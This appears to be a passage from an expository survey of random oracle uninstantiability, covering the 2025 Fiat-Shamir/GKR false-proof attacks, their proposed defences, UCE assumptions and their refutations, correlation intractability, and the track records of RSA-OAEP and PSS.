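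Zhandry's *Augmented Random Oracles* describes the counterexample as an ordinary encryption scheme with an obfuscated program added to each ciphertext. The program contains the message *m* and a value y = G(r), where r is part of the coins and G is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. Anyone can run the program on the code of a function f, and it outputs *m* if G(f(*m*)) = y.

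With truly random coins, the added program is harmless. Nobody can distinguish y from a random string of the same length, and such a string is almost certainly not an output of G. If y were replaced by a random string, the program would almost certainly never output the message, and obfuscation would make it indistinguishable from a program that always refuses. But after the transform, r is part of the hash of *m* and the public data. An attacker who doesn't know *m* can write a function f that computes this part of the hash for any message and give its code to the program, which then outputs *m*. Zhandry later replaced obfuscation in this result with a form of learning with errors, a more standard assumption about noisy linear equations.

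In *Rate-1 Incompressible Encryption from Standard Assumptions*, Branco, Döttling and Dujmović report another uninstantiable scheme, this one for a newer security goal called incompressible encryption. Incompressible encryption produces large ciphertexts and is meant to make mass surveillance expensive. In its security game, one attacker sees the whole ciphertext and passes on a note somewhat shorter than the ciphertext. A second attacker gets the note and the secret key and tries to learn about the message. The scheme is simple, and it is secure in this game with a random oracle but broken with every real hash function. Branco and colleagues gave this as a reason to look for constructions that don't need a random oracle.

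### Generic groups and ideal ciphers

*Adapting the Weaknesses of the Random Oracle Model to the Generic Group Model* (Dent, 2002) applies the 1998 argument to the generic group model. In a real group, an efficient program replaces the model's random labels. The program computes the label f_s(x) of an exponent x, where the seed s describes the group.

Let p be the number of elements in the group. For each seed s, Dent's relation pairs the exponent s mod p with that exponent's label in the group that s describes. Seeds have the same length in bits as p, so at most two of them leave the same remainder, and each exponent appears in at most two pairs. A random labelling therefore almost never satisfies the relation at an exponent the attacker can find. In a real group, the attacker knows s and can satisfy the relation by computing s mod p.

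Dent then imagined a service that finds the discrete logarithm of any element for anyone who presents an exponent satisfying the relation. A generic attacker can't use the service, so Shoup's bound on the difficulty of finding discrete logarithms still holds, apart from a negligible probability. In a real group, an attacker can find a discrete logarithm with one request. Dent next replaced the relation with one that covers all groups, as in the 1998 proof, and used CS proofs to keep the checks efficient. If any signature scheme is secure in the generic group model, an altered version is therefore still secure there but reveals its key in every real group.

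Unlike index calculus, Dent's attack needs only a program that computes the labels, so switching to elliptic curves doesn't stop it. But like the 1998 attack, it works only on a scheme with the flaw built in. Black's *The Ideal-Cipher Model, Revisited* gives a similar result for the ideal cipher model, using a hash function built from a block cipher.

### Attacks that need the code

All the uninstantiability results known when Zhandry surveyed them work by giving the hash function's code to a tool that takes programs as input, such as a proof system or an obfuscator, which is impossible with a random oracle because it has no code. Zhandry therefore proposed a model with a second oracle, which represents such tools and can run programs that query the random oracle. In this model, Encrypt-with-Hash and the Fiat-Shamir transform are insecure in general, as they are with real hash functions.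 However, Fiat-Shamir is sound in the model if the original protocol resists even cheaters with unlimited computing power. Encrypt-with-Hash is secure if the original encryption scheme has a stronger property called lossiness, which means that nobody can tell its public keys from ones under which ciphertexts contain almost no information about the message.

A proof in this model means that an attack on every instantiation would need a new technique. But this applies only to transforms that treat their cryptographic ingredients as interchangeable. Zhandry proved that the new model is equivalent to the ordinary random oracle model for a complete scheme whose security game has a single attacker. The 1998 signature scheme, with all its ingredients written out, would therefore still count as secure in the new model. Zhandry also observed that uninstantiability results had never led to an attack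 on a real system. That was true until 2025, when cryptographers broke a type of proof protocol already in use.

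## From contrived examples to attacks on protocols in use

Blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments, are slow because thousands of computers check every transaction. An outside server can reduce this work by checking a large batch of transactions and publishing a short proof that it ran the checking program correctly. Designers usually build such proof systems as interactive protocols and then make them non-interactive with the Fiat-Shamir transform, so the security proofs assume a random oracle. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, showed that an attacker can make one popular family of these systems accept false statements, whichever hash function replaces the oracle.

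According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), the work began with a bounty that the Ethereum Foundation wanted to offer for breaking Fiat-Shamir proofs that used the hash function Poseidon. The foundation invited Ron Rothblum to review the announcement, and he pointed out that cryptographers already knew of contrived protocols that fail with every hash function. Ethereum's own cryptographers had not heard of them.

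### What the GKR protocol checks

The GKR protocol is named after its designers, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. It checks the output of an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications arranged in layers. The circuit's depth is the number of layers. All values in the circuit belong to a finite field, such as the integers modulo a large prime. In the version used in practice, the prover claims that some input w, the witness, makes a circuit C output y. The verifier should be able to check this with far less work than running C.

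To make this possible, the protocol turns lists of numbers into polynomials. For a list of two numbers, the polynomial is the straight line that has the first number as its value at X = 0 and the second at X = 1. Longer lists need more variables. The protocol then has four steps:

1. The prover sends y and a commitment to w, which is a short string that ties the prover to one choice of w.
2. The verifier picks a random point r and evaluates the claimed output's polynomial there.
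3. The prover shows that the true output's polynomial has the same value at r. It works through the circuit layer by layer, and in each layer further random challenges turn a claim about that layer into a claim about the one before it.
4. The last claim is about w, and the prover settles it using the commitment.

If the claimed output is false, its line differs from the true one, and two different lines cross at most once. In a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, a random r falls where they cross with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The Fiat-Shamir transform replaces the random r with a hash of the circuit's digest, the claimed output, the commitment and any public input.

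### A circuit that computes its own challenge

A cheating prover wants the true and false polynomials to cross at r. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* that the prover can't arrange this by computing r and then writing it into the circuit, because any change to the circuit changes its digest, which changes r.

Khovratovich and colleagues avoid the circularity by putting the code of the hash function into the circuit and supplying the circuit's digest as the witness. Their circuit does the following:

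1. Read the witness w as the digest of a circuit.
2. Compute the commitment to w.
3. Compute γ, the hash of w, the output (0, 0) and that commitment.
4. Output (γ, γ − 1).

The two numbers in the output always differ by one, so no witness can produce (0, 0). The prover claims that one does, and uses the circuit's own digest as w. Then γ is the hash of the same data that the verifier hashes, so γ = r. The line for the true output is γ − X, which is zero at X = r. The line for the false output is zero everywhere, so the two lines meet at r. For example, in the field of integers modulo 101, if the hash is 30, the true output is (30, 29) and the lines meet only at X = 30, the point that the hash selects. Every later claim is true, so the prover can finish the proof honestly and the verifier always accepts.

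This is the diagonal argument of 1998 in a new setting, and it works for every hash function and commitment scheme, provided the protocol allows deep enough circuits. Suppose a circuit needs depth a to compute the commitment and depth b to compute the hash. By the theorem, if the protocol allows circuits of depth a + b plus a small constant, it is unsound, meaning that an efficient prover can get it to accept a false statement.

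### Altering a circuit without changing what it computes

The second theorem is more worrying because it applies to almost any computation, not just to this peculiar circuit, whose output nobody has much reason to care about. Given a circuit C, an input x* and a desired output y*, an efficient algorithm produces a new circuit that computes the same function as C, along with a valid-looking proof that some witness makes the new circuit output y* on x*. The witness must be at least as long as a circuit digest. If C has depth d and outputs ℓ numbers, the new circuit has depth d + a, plus a term of order b·log ℓ.

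The new circuit ends with a selector, which takes p, q, u and v and computes (p − q)(u − v) + v. The result is u if p is one more than q, and v if p and q are equal. The circuit runs C to get the true output y, computes a number γ, and feeds the selector γ, γ − 1, y and y*. The first input is always one more than the second, so the selector always returns y.

The cheating prover claims the output y* and begins the proof as if the selector had received 0, 0, y and y*. This leads to a claim about the false list's polynomial at a point that the hash determines. The false list differs from the true one only in its first two entries, and the two polynomials agree wherever the first coordinate of the point is γ. The circuit therefore calculates γ by simulating this part of the exchange in advance, including the hash. When the witness is the circuit's own digest, the simulation matches the real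 exchange, and the claim about the false list is also true of the true list.

Quanta Magazine gives the example of a program that grades homework. The altered program would grade every student accurately, but a student with wrong answers could still prove that it had marked those answers correct. Testing would never reveal the problem, because the program's outputs are always right. An auditor would have to find the extra code, and Khovratovich and colleagues warn that obfuscation could make this difficult.

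### Who has to choose the circuit

In both attacks, the prover chooses or alters the circuit after learning which hash function and commitment scheme the system uses. Neither attack works against a verifier who accepts proofs about only one circuit, written by a trustworthy person without reference to the hash function.

Fixing the circuit does not always help, however. Khovratovich and colleagues also describe a fixed circuit that runs any program contained in the witness. The prover supplies a program that reproduces its own code to predict the challenge. The circuit contains neither the hash function nor the commitment scheme, but it has to be very deep, which makes this attack less practical. A less demanding variant works on circuits that evaluate other circuits, provided the commitment to two pieces of data is the sum of their separate commitments.

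Expander, a proof system from the company Polyhedra, used a version of the vulnerable protocol. Khovratovich and colleagues told Polyhedra about the attack before they published it, and the company patched Expander along the lines they suggested. (This was unrelated to an implementation bug that OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes in six systems, including Expander, which did not always include the statement in the hash.)

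The attack doesn't seem to work where GKR checks only very simple circuits, such as one that multiplies a list of numbers. These circuits have a standard form with no room for extra code. Ordinary signatures such as Schnorr's also appear safe, because the underlying protocol proves knowledge of a secret key and never runs a program that the signer supplies. Gjøsteen (2025) wrote in *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir transformation (Pseudorandom Oracles based on Hash Functions)* that the result does not affect such traditional uses of the transform.

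### Statements generated by a program

Many newer proof systems check a set of equations in which the product of two linear expressions equals a third. Software generates these equations from a program that the user supplies. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the attack to systems that derive their challenges from the program instead of from the equations.

If the conversion is expressive enough, an adversary who controls the program can break the system. The attack applies to any protocol in which a cheating prover can prepare an acceptable transcript before the equations are fixed. Fenzi showed that variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, have this weakness, so the problem is not limited to GKR.

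Fenzi also proved that the system can be repaired by making the first challenge a hash of the generated equations. It is then as sound as the same protocol with equations that weren't generated by a program. The theorem doesn't establish whether that simpler protocol is sound with a real hash function. The repair also wouldn't have stopped the GKR attack, because the hash there already covers the circuit.

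### Encryption schemes that share a hash function

A related flaw turned up in authenticated encryption, which uses a shared key both to hide a message and to detect tampering. Ordinary authenticated encryption does not guarantee that a ciphertext decrypts under only one key, so someone who can choose the keys may be able to construct a ciphertext that decrypts under two. A scheme has committing security if nobody can feasibly construct such a ciphertext or find any other two different inputs that encrypt to the same ciphertext.

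Cryptographers have published transforms meant to add this property to any authenticated encryption scheme using a hash function. *Committing Authenticated Encryption* (Chen and Karadžić, 2025) presents some of them. The security proofs treat the hash function as a random oracle but the original encryption scheme as an ordinary algorithm with no access to the oracle.

In practice the original scheme can depend on the same hash function that the transform uses. Minematsu and Inoue (2026), in *Do not Mix Models*, used this to find practical attacks on several of the transforms, including those of Chen and Karadžić. Most of the attacks work with every hash function. The encryption schemes used in the attacks have a natural structure, such as a standard encryption mode followed by a message authentication code, so a designer could not dismiss them as easily as the 1998 signature scheme. Minematsu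 and Inoue repaired the transforms with small changes and proved the new versions secure without an ideal component.

These attacks refute the claim that the transforms are safe with any encryption scheme. A particular combination may still be secure if its encryption scheme is independent of the hash function.

### What the idealized proofs left out

In each of these cases the random oracle proof is correct, but it assumes that everything around the oracle is independent of it. *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) explains how this assumption arises with Fiat-Shamir. The proof first fixes an interactive protocol and then introduces the oracle, so the circuit that the prover chooses cannot query it. Once a real hash function replaces the oracle, the circuit can contain the function's code.

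In all of these attacks, therefore, an input to the system or a neighbouring component can depend on the code of the real component. The input is a circuit in the GKR attack and a program in Fenzi's, while Minematsu and Inoue exploited a neighbouring encryption scheme. To rule out such attacks, a designer would have to extend Bellare and Rogaway's independence requirement from the protocol to everything that users supply.

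Some systems cannot satisfy this stricter requirement. Many blockchain systems combine proofs recursively, by proving that they have correctly verified a thousand earlier proofs. The verification program has to compute the Fiat-Shamir hash, so even an honest circuit contains the hash function's code. A random oracle has no code to put in the circuit. Fuchsbauer and Sefranek (2026) note in *Plonk Without Random Oracles* that a random oracle proof does not justify using a system recursively.

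Meeting the condition does not guarantee failure. *Micali’s SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (Guan and Yogev, 2025) studies Micali's short proofs, which the 1998 counterexample used. With some commitment schemes, these proofs are unsound for every hash function, but no single attack works against every choice of components.

### Defences

Khovratovich and colleagues suggested making sure the circuit is too shallow to compute the hash, either by using a deeper hash function or by splitting up the circuit and committing to intermediate values. They know of no attack on systems that do this, but nobody has proved such systems secure. Arnon and Yogev consider the approach impractical in general. The verifier also has to compute the hash, so if the hash takes more work than the circuit, the verifier would do less work by running the circuit.

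Their alternative, XFS, adds a puzzle that takes a long time to solve but little time to check:

1. The prover hashes the statement and its commitment to get the puzzle.
2. It solves the puzzle, which takes more steps than the circuit has gates.
3. It hashes the statement, commitment and solution together to get the challenge.

The circuit is now too small to solve the puzzle and predict the challenge. The prover can't put the solution in the witness either, because the witness determines the commitment and so must be fixed before the puzzle exists. A Bitcoin-style puzzle, in which the prover searches for an input whose hash starts with enough zeros, would be unsafe here because one lucky guess can solve it. Arnon and Yogev instead require the prover to hash a long list into a tree and reveal a few random branches for the verifier to check. A prover who skipped half of the tree would almost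 certainly fail.

Arnon and Yogev proved XFS secure in a model where the circuit can also query the random oracle. The ordinary Fiat-Shamir transform fails in this model, so the model captures the recent attacks. But the proof covers only protocols with three messages, and GKR, the protocol that prompted the work, has more. GKR also needs a short description of the circuit, which doesn't exist if the circuit contains a random oracle. However, the known attack on GKR doesn't exploit the short description, and the puzzle appears to block that attack. Arnon and Yogev also list some contrived protocols that remain insecure under XFS.

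*Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK* (Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues, 2025) describes three defences in Longfellow, a proof system from Google that uses GKR. Longfellow proves only one specific computation, uses a hash function deeper than its circuit, and adds a form of the XFS puzzle. The outside reviewers judged these measures adequate. The restriction to one computation seems the most reassuring, because it prevents the attacker from choosing the circuit, while the other two only make the hash harder to predict.

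A computer-checked proof that covers only the interactive protocol doesn't show that the protocol is still sound after the Fiat-Shamir transform. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026), for example, does not analyze the transform and cites the 2025 attack.

### How much the attack matters

Cryptographers disagree about the practical danger. The security expert Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, found the result exciting in theory but did not expect it to lead to real-world attacks, because the situations it covers are "still highly contrived". Justin Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Quanta Magazine that he worried more in the near term about ordinary bugs in Fiat-Shamir implementations. He argued that developers are unlikely to pick a program containing the malicious code, since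 other programs would probably be more efficient.

Ran Canetti, who co-wrote the 1998 paper, thinks the attack is probably serious. Programmers often modify code to run on other systems, and an attacker could slip something into a large program without an auditor noticing. Yogev believes a thief could easily use the attack to steal money. Gjøsteen thought everything might be more or less fine if people choose their circuits independently of the hash function, but he was sarcastic about the cryptocurrency world's honesty.

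Schneier's description fits the circuits better than the protocol. Designers could avoid the older counterexamples by not deploying strange protocols, but here the protocol is standard and the strange part is an input. The risk therefore depends on who writes the programs. It is small for a company that proves one short, public program of its own, and much larger for a service that accepts programs from strangers.

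In *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)*, Green compares the problem to a games console that is secure until someone inserts a malicious game. He writes that in the best case, developers only have to check their programs for one more kind of backdoor, and any backdoor they miss harms only the application that contains it. In his worst case, a malicious program somewhere in a tree of recursive proofs might undermine the proofs of honest programs elsewhere. Green doubts that this can happen, but no security proof currently rules it out.

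## Replacing the random oracle with a stated assumption

No real hash function has every property of a random oracle, but a proof usually needs only a few of them. Cryptographers have therefore tried to state those properties and assume only that a real hash function has them. The proof then holds in the standard model, and an attack on the scheme would show that one of the proof's stated assumptions is false.

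Ran Canetti began this search in 1997. Early work looked for properties that follow from standard assumptions, but these turned out to have few uses. In *Instantiating Random Oracles via UCEs* (2013), Bellare, Hoang and Keelveedhi instead looked for a property with many uses, and were willing to assume that some hash functions have it.

### Universal computational extractors

Their property concerns a keyed hash function H, where H(k, x) is the hash of x under a random key k. The key eventually becomes public, like the seed in the 1998 theorem. The definition uses a game with two cooperating programs, the source and the distinguisher:

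1. The challenger picks k and flips a coin to decide whether an oracle will compute H(k, x) or act as a random oracle.
2. The source, which does not know k, queries the oracle and then writes a message L, called the leakage.
3. The distinguisher receives k and L and guesses which oracle the source had.

Without a further restriction, the two programs can always win, because the source can leak an input x with its answer y and the distinguisher can check whether H(k, x) = y. The definition therefore considers only unpredictable sources. A source is unpredictable if no efficient program has more than a negligible chance of finding any of the source's inputs when the source queries a random oracle and the program receives L and can query the same oracle. H is a universal computational extractor (UCE) if no efficient distinguisher has more than a negligible advantage with any efficient, unpredictable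 source. Roughly, the hashes look random even to someone who has the key, as long as the inputs stay hidden.

The diagonal attack of 1998 doesn't work against a UCE, because the source would have to hash the function's seed without knowing it. The same restriction limits what UCEs can do. In Full Domain Hash the forger knows every message it hashes, so Bellare and colleagues did not expect UCEs to help there.

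### A proof for deterministic encryption

Encrypt-with-Hash, which replaces the random coins of an encryption scheme with a hash, shows how a UCE is used. The owner adds the hash key k to the public key, and the sender encrypts *m* with H(k, *m*) as the coins, with the public encryption key also included in the hash input. The attacker in the security game has two stages. The first stage chooses two lists of messages without seeing the public key, and every message must be hard to guess. The second stage receives the public key and the encryption of one list, and guesses which list was encrypted.

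Suppose the attacker guesses right 60 per cent of the time. The source generates a pair of encryption keys, runs the attacker's first stage and picks one of the two lists at random. It gets the coins for each message from its oracle, encrypts the list, and leaks the public encryption key, the ciphertexts and its choice of list. The distinguisher adds k to the public key, runs the attacker's second stage, and answers "real" if the attacker guesses the right list.

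If the oracle computed H, this is the attack on Encrypt-with-Hash, so the distinguisher answers "real" 60 per cent of the time. If the oracle was random, the coins were truly random and the ciphertexts came from the original encryption scheme, which is secure, so the attacker guesses right only about half the time. The ten-point difference contradicts the assumption that H is a UCE, provided the source is unpredictable. The source is unpredictable because anyone who found one of its inputs in the leakage would have recovered a hard-to-guess message from ordinary ciphertexts.

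This was the first standard-model proof for a deterministic encryption scheme that met the full security definition. The scheme stays as fast as before with HMAC as the keyed hash function, which Bellare and colleagues suggested. They gave eleven applications of the condition, including OAEP and the storage audit for which indifferentiability had failed. Oded Goldreich, a co-author of the 1998 counterexamples, called the condition "quite complex" in his comments on the paper, but thought its many applications showed it was useful.

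### How obfuscation refuted the first version

The paper appeared in August 2013, and that month three other cryptographers told its authors that the assumption was false if indistinguishability obfuscation exists. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation and UCEs* (Brzuska, Farshim and Mittelbach, 2014) describes the attack. The source picks a random x, queries the oracle on it and receives y. It then writes a program that takes a key k and outputs 1 if H(k, x) = y and 0 otherwise. It leaks an obfuscated copy to the distinguisher, which runs it on the real key. The output is always 1 if the oracle computed H, and almost always 0 if it was random.

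The harder part is to show that the leakage hides x. Suppose that keys have 128 bits and hashes have 256. For a given x, the 2¹²⁸ possible keys produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes. A random y is one of these with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Otherwise the program outputs 0 for every key, so its behaviour is the same as that of a program that ignores its input and always outputs 0. Obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable, and the second contains no information about x. (If the keys are longer, the source can test several inputs at once.)

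The refutation depends on obfuscation. In 2013 cryptographers had only a candidate obfuscator, based on new assumptions, but they have since constructed one from better-studied assumptions.

### The repaired versions

Brzuska and colleagues proposed giving the program that tries to find the source's inputs unlimited computing time, while still limiting its oracle queries. This program can then reverse-engineer the obfuscated program and find x, so the attacking source no longer counts as unpredictable. The attack would work again with an obfuscator that resisted unlimited computing power, but such an obfuscator can exist only if the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP, collapses to its second level. Most complexity theorists think this is very unlikely.

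Bellare and colleagues independently made the same change, known as statistical unpredictability. Under it, the proofs still hold for the storage audit and for a scheme that encrypts messages that depend on the secret key, among others. The proof for Encrypt-with-Hash above does not, because a program with unlimited time could decrypt the leaked ciphertexts.

To recover such applications, Bellare and colleagues kept the original condition but restricted how the source works. In one version, a preparatory program that cannot query the oracle passes strings to many small programs. Each small program can make only a few queries and runs too briefly to obfuscate anything. Brzuska and colleagues also broke this version. Their preparatory program computes an encoded form of the obfuscated program, except for the bits that depend on y. For each of those bits, it supplies two candidate values, and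 a small program makes one query, reads one bit of the answer and selects the correct candidate.

Another version, called "split-source", separates the program that chooses the inputs from the one that sees the hashes, so neither knows both an input x and its hash y. Oddly, if H′ applies a one-way permutation π to its input and then hashes the result with H, H′ always fails this definition, however good H is. The first program leaks π(x), the second leaks the hash, and the distinguisher compares that hash with H(k, π(x)). Later work showed that indistinguishability obfuscation rules out the split-source version for every hash function.

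*Using Indistinguishability Obfuscation via UCEs* (Brzuska and Mittelbach, 2014) uses obfuscation to construct a restricted class of UCEs, the first in the standard model. *Universal Computational Extractors from Lattice Assumptions* (Chen and Mao, 2024) gives constructions based on lattices. The statistical version of UCE is the main one that remains plausible, and Brzuska and Mittelbach note that it is enough for a large class of applications in *Universal Computational Extractors and the Superfluous Padding Assumption for Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2015). They also introduce a new assumption about obfuscation in that paper.

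### Assumptions made to fit a proof

Bellare and colleagues had checked their definition by constructing a UCE from a random oracle. They compared this to how cryptographers test new assumptions about groups in the generic group model. The check could not detect the attack, because a random oracle has no code to obfuscate. Testing an assumption in an ideal model can therefore miss the same kind of attack as proving a whole scheme secure there.

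Still, the assumption improved on "H behaves like a random oracle", which is too vague to refute. I find the later restrictions on sources less convincing. Bellare and colleagues designed them to exclude a known attack while keeping the proofs they wanted, and new attacks soon followed. Statistical unpredictability is better justified, because a general result about obfuscators explains why the attack fails.

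Lattice cryptography has a similar case in evasive LWE, a family of assumptions that cryptographers introduced in 2022 to prove the security of constructions that had long resisted proof. *Simple and General Counterexamples to Evasive LWE*, by Jain, Mathialagan and colleagues, presents a simple attack on every private-coin variant, meaning those in which the attacker does not see the random choices behind part of the problem.

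### Correlation intractability for particular relations

A UCE doesn't help with the Fiat-Shamir transform either, because a cheating prover knows what it is hashing. The natural property to assume instead is correlation intractability. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi ruled it out for all evasive relations at once, but a given protocol needs it only for particular relations.

Suppose that in a three-message protocol, when the statement is false, a cheating prover can answer at most one challenge, bad(α), for each commitment α. The transform is then sound if the hash function is correlation intractable for the relation consisting of the pairs (α, bad(α)).

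Cryptographers can now build such hash functions when a program of limited size can compute bad(α). They fix the size limit first, then make the seed longer than any input such a program can read, which blocks the diagonal argument. One construction, by Canetti, Alex Lombardi and Daniel Wichs, uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data and get an encrypted result. The seed is an encrypted program P, and the hash of α is the encryption of P(α) that this computation produces.

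In the real system, P is a dummy. Because the encryption hides P, the proof can replace P with a program that decrypts bad(α) and outputs a different value. If α hashed to bad(α), decrypting that hash would give P(α), but P(α) was chosen to differ from the decryption of bad(α), which is a contradiction. The new P contains the decryption key, so the argument also assumes that it is safe to encrypt a key under itself. In 2019 Chris Peikert and Sina Shiehian removed that assumption with a construction based on learning with errors alone.

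The Fiat-Shamir transform is thus provably sound for some protocols without any ideal component. In 2021 Ruta Jawale and colleagues proved this for the original GKR protocol, assuming a stronger form of learning with errors. But in the version that Khovratovich and colleagues attacked, the prover starts with a short commitment to a witness. Many witnesses fit the same commitment, and each may have its own bad challenge, so bad(α) isn't well defined.

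*Provably-Secure NIZKs From Multi-Round Oracle Proofs* (Ganesh and Weiss, 2026) extended the method to protocols with several rounds in which the verifier reads only parts of the prover's messages. It uses a commitment scheme from which the security proof can extract the committed data. The protocol must also have a property the paper calls doom checkability, which roughly means that an efficient program can tell whether a partial conversation will lead the verifier to reject. The paper showed that protocols based on "MPC in the head" have this property. In these protocols, the prover simulates a computation shared among several parties and lets the verifier inspect some of them.

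### The barrier to a universal result

A single hash function that made the Fiat-Shamir transform sound for every three-message protocol in which even a prover with unlimited computing power can't cheat would be simpler. Barak, Lindell and Vadhan conjectured in 2003 that such functions exist. In *Why “Fiat-Shamir for Proofs” Lacks a Proof*, Bitansky, Dachman-Soled and colleagues showed that the conjecture cannot be proved by any reduction that treats both the attacker and the protocol as black boxes and starts from an assumption in the form of a game, such as the hardness of factoring or learning with errors.

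Their argument uses a hypothetical attacker that breaks the hash function with unlimited computing power, but whose answers an efficient program can imitate. A reduction from factoring would have to factor numbers with this attacker's help. Since the reduction can't distinguish the attacker from the imitation, it would also factor numbers with the imitation's help. The reduction and the imitation are both efficient, so if such a reduction exists, factoring is easy.

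For many specific protocols, Bitansky and colleagues also ruled out black-box reductions from any assumption whose challenger is efficient. The lattice results apply to protocols with extra structure, often a commitment key with a trapdoor that lets the proof compute the bad challenge. These results don't refute the 2003 conjecture, which Bitansky and colleagues consider highly believable, but proving it would require a new kind of assumption or a reduction that uses the code of the attacker or the protocol.

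### Full Domain Hash from obfuscation

Brzuska and colleagues report that Hohenberger, Sahai and Waters used indistinguishability obfuscation to replace the random oracle in Full Domain Hash. In the basic version, the hash function is an obfuscated program containing the signer's public key and the secret key of a pseudorandom function. For each message, it computes a pseudorandom r and outputs f(r). The inverter in the random oracle proof also produced its hashes by choosing the signature first. Since r is a valid signature for the message, the scheme is secure only if the obfuscation prevents anyone from extracting r. The proof sets the hash of a single message to the challenge y, and the forger must name that message in advance.

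### A richer ideal model

Zhandry's augmented random oracle model keeps the hash function ideal and adds a second oracle for tools such as obfuscators. The attacker and the ingredients of a scheme may use the second oracle, but the transform under study may not. The proof has to work for any second oracle that makes only polynomially many queries to the random oracle.

Ingredients can also query the random oracle directly, so the model can detect conflicts between components that share a hash function, like those Minematsu and Inoue exploited. Hashing a random public string together with the message prevents that kind of conflict in Encrypt-with-Hash but doesn't stop the attack based on obfuscation. To stop both, Zhandry requires lossy encryption, which cryptographers can build efficiently from most standard tools.

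### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | What would refute the assumption | Schemes covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE with statistical unpredictability | A winning source and distinguisher, with a proof that the source is unpredictable | Several kinds of scheme in which the hash inputs stay hidden | Low, if HMAC is a suitable hash function |
| Correlation intractability from lattices | A fast algorithm for learning with errors | Fiat-Shamir for protocols with the right structure | A far slower hash function |
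| Obfuscated hash function | An attack on the obfuscator or on f | Full Domain Hash | Impractical at present |
| Augmented random oracle | No single test, because the hash function is still ideal | Transforms whose ingredients meet stronger conditions | Ordinary hash functions, sometimes with costlier ingredients |

The lattice assumption is the easiest to test, because anyone can check a claimed solution to a set of noisy equations. A UCE is harder to test, because running the attack of Brzuska and colleagues would show only that the distinguisher wins. We would still have to rely on the obfuscator being secure to know that the source is unpredictable.

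Deployed systems mostly keep SHA-256 and the random oracle proof because the alternatives are slow. Some protocols designed without a random oracle have also turned out weaker than those they were meant to replace. Zhandry found two natural security properties that separate standard-model constructions can achieve but that, assuming a strong form of obfuscation, no single hash function can have together. Zhandry concludes that SHA-2 probably lacks one of the two, which requires the function to stay hard to invert for someone with side information about the input. Even a well-designed hash function may therefore lack a property that some slower construction has, which weakens the case for treating that construction as evidence that the fast scheme is secure.

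## What the record of deployed schemes shows

Some schemes with random oracle proofs have been in use for more than twenty years, with ordinary hash functions in place of the oracle. Several have failed. If an attack would also have worked with a true random oracle, then replacing the oracle with a real hash function did not cause the failure.

### RSA-OAEP

Bellare and Rogaway proposed OAEP in 1994 as a way to pad a short message before encrypting it with RSA. The industry standard PKCS #1 adopted it in 1998. That same year, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt messages that used the standard's older padding, which had no security proof, by sending a server about a million altered ciphertexts and noting which ones it rejected.

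OAEP uses two hash functions, G and H, which the proof treats as random oracles. To encrypt *m*, the sender does the following:

1. Add a block of zeros to *m* and pick a random r.
2. Compute s by XORing the padded message with G(r).
3. Compute t = r ⊕ H(s).
4. Join s and t into one number and apply the RSA function f.

The receiver inverts f, computes r = t ⊕ H(s), removes the mask G(r), and rejects the ciphertext if the zeros are missing.

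Bellare and Rogaway argued that nobody could make a valid ciphertext without querying G at r and H at s. A reduction could then decrypt without the secret key by searching the attacker's queries. In 2001 Shoup noticed that this fails once the attacker has the ciphertext it wants to break, because the attacker can build a new ciphertext from that one without knowing r.

Shoup imagined a trapdoor permutation that reveals s and hides only t, so that f(s, t) = (s, f₀(t)). He also supposed that anyone can turn f₀(t) into f₀(t ⊕ d) for any d. To change the message by δ, the attacker replaces s with s′ = s ⊕ δ, without changing the part that covers the zeros, and replaces t with t′ = t ⊕ H(s) ⊕ H(s′). The receiver then computes t′ ⊕ H(s′) = t ⊕ H(s), which is the original r, so the zeros are intact and the decrypted message is *m* ⊕ δ. The attacker removes δ to recover *m* without ever querying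 G at r. Shoup concluded that no black-box reduction can prove OAEP secure for every trapdoor permutation.

RSA does not have these properties, and the same year Fujisaki, Okamoto, Pointcheval and Stern published a proof for RSA. An attacker who learns anything about the message must query H at s, which makes up most of the bits of the number x = (s, t). The reduction runs the attacker on its challenge xᵉ and again on (a·x)ᵉ for a random a. It then has the leading bits of both x and a·x modulo N, from which it can solve for the rest of x. Because the attacker has to succeed both times, the reduction's success probability is roughly the square of the attacker's, so the guarantee is weak at ordinary key lengths. Shoup also proposed OAEP+, a variant that replaces the zeros with a hash of r and *m* and works for any trapdoor permutation, but the standard kept OAEP.

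Also in 2001, James Manger published a working attack unrelated to the gap. The padded message is one byte shorter than the modulus N, so software first checks that the decrypted number is below a bound B, and then checks the zeros. Some programs reported the two failures differently. An attacker who has the ciphertext xᵉ can compute (k·x)ᵉ, send it, and learn whether k·x modulo N is below B. If the attacker doubles k until the reply changes, x lies between B/k and 2B/k, and each further query cuts the range roughly in half. For a 2,048-bit key, a little over 2,000 queries recover the message.

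Manger's attack needs only the type of error message or the time the software took to fail, which *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) classes as a side channel. The proof assumes that all rejections look the same, so neither a random oracle nor a correct proof in 1994 would have prevented the attack.

### PSS and Schnorr signatures

PSS, which has a nearly tight proof in the random oracle model, became part of PKCS #1 in 2002. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the protocol that secures web pages, requires PSS for RSA signatures made during connection set-up. Nobody has published an attack on the scheme itself.

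However, the older PKCS #1 signature padding, which web certificates still use widely, also has a clean record. Known forgeries, such as one Bleichenbacher described in 2006, rely on software that doesn't check the padding fully. Jager, Kakvi and May published the first random oracle proof for the older scheme only in 2018, and it requires longer digests than people normally use. PSS's clean record is therefore weak evidence that its proof made a difference.

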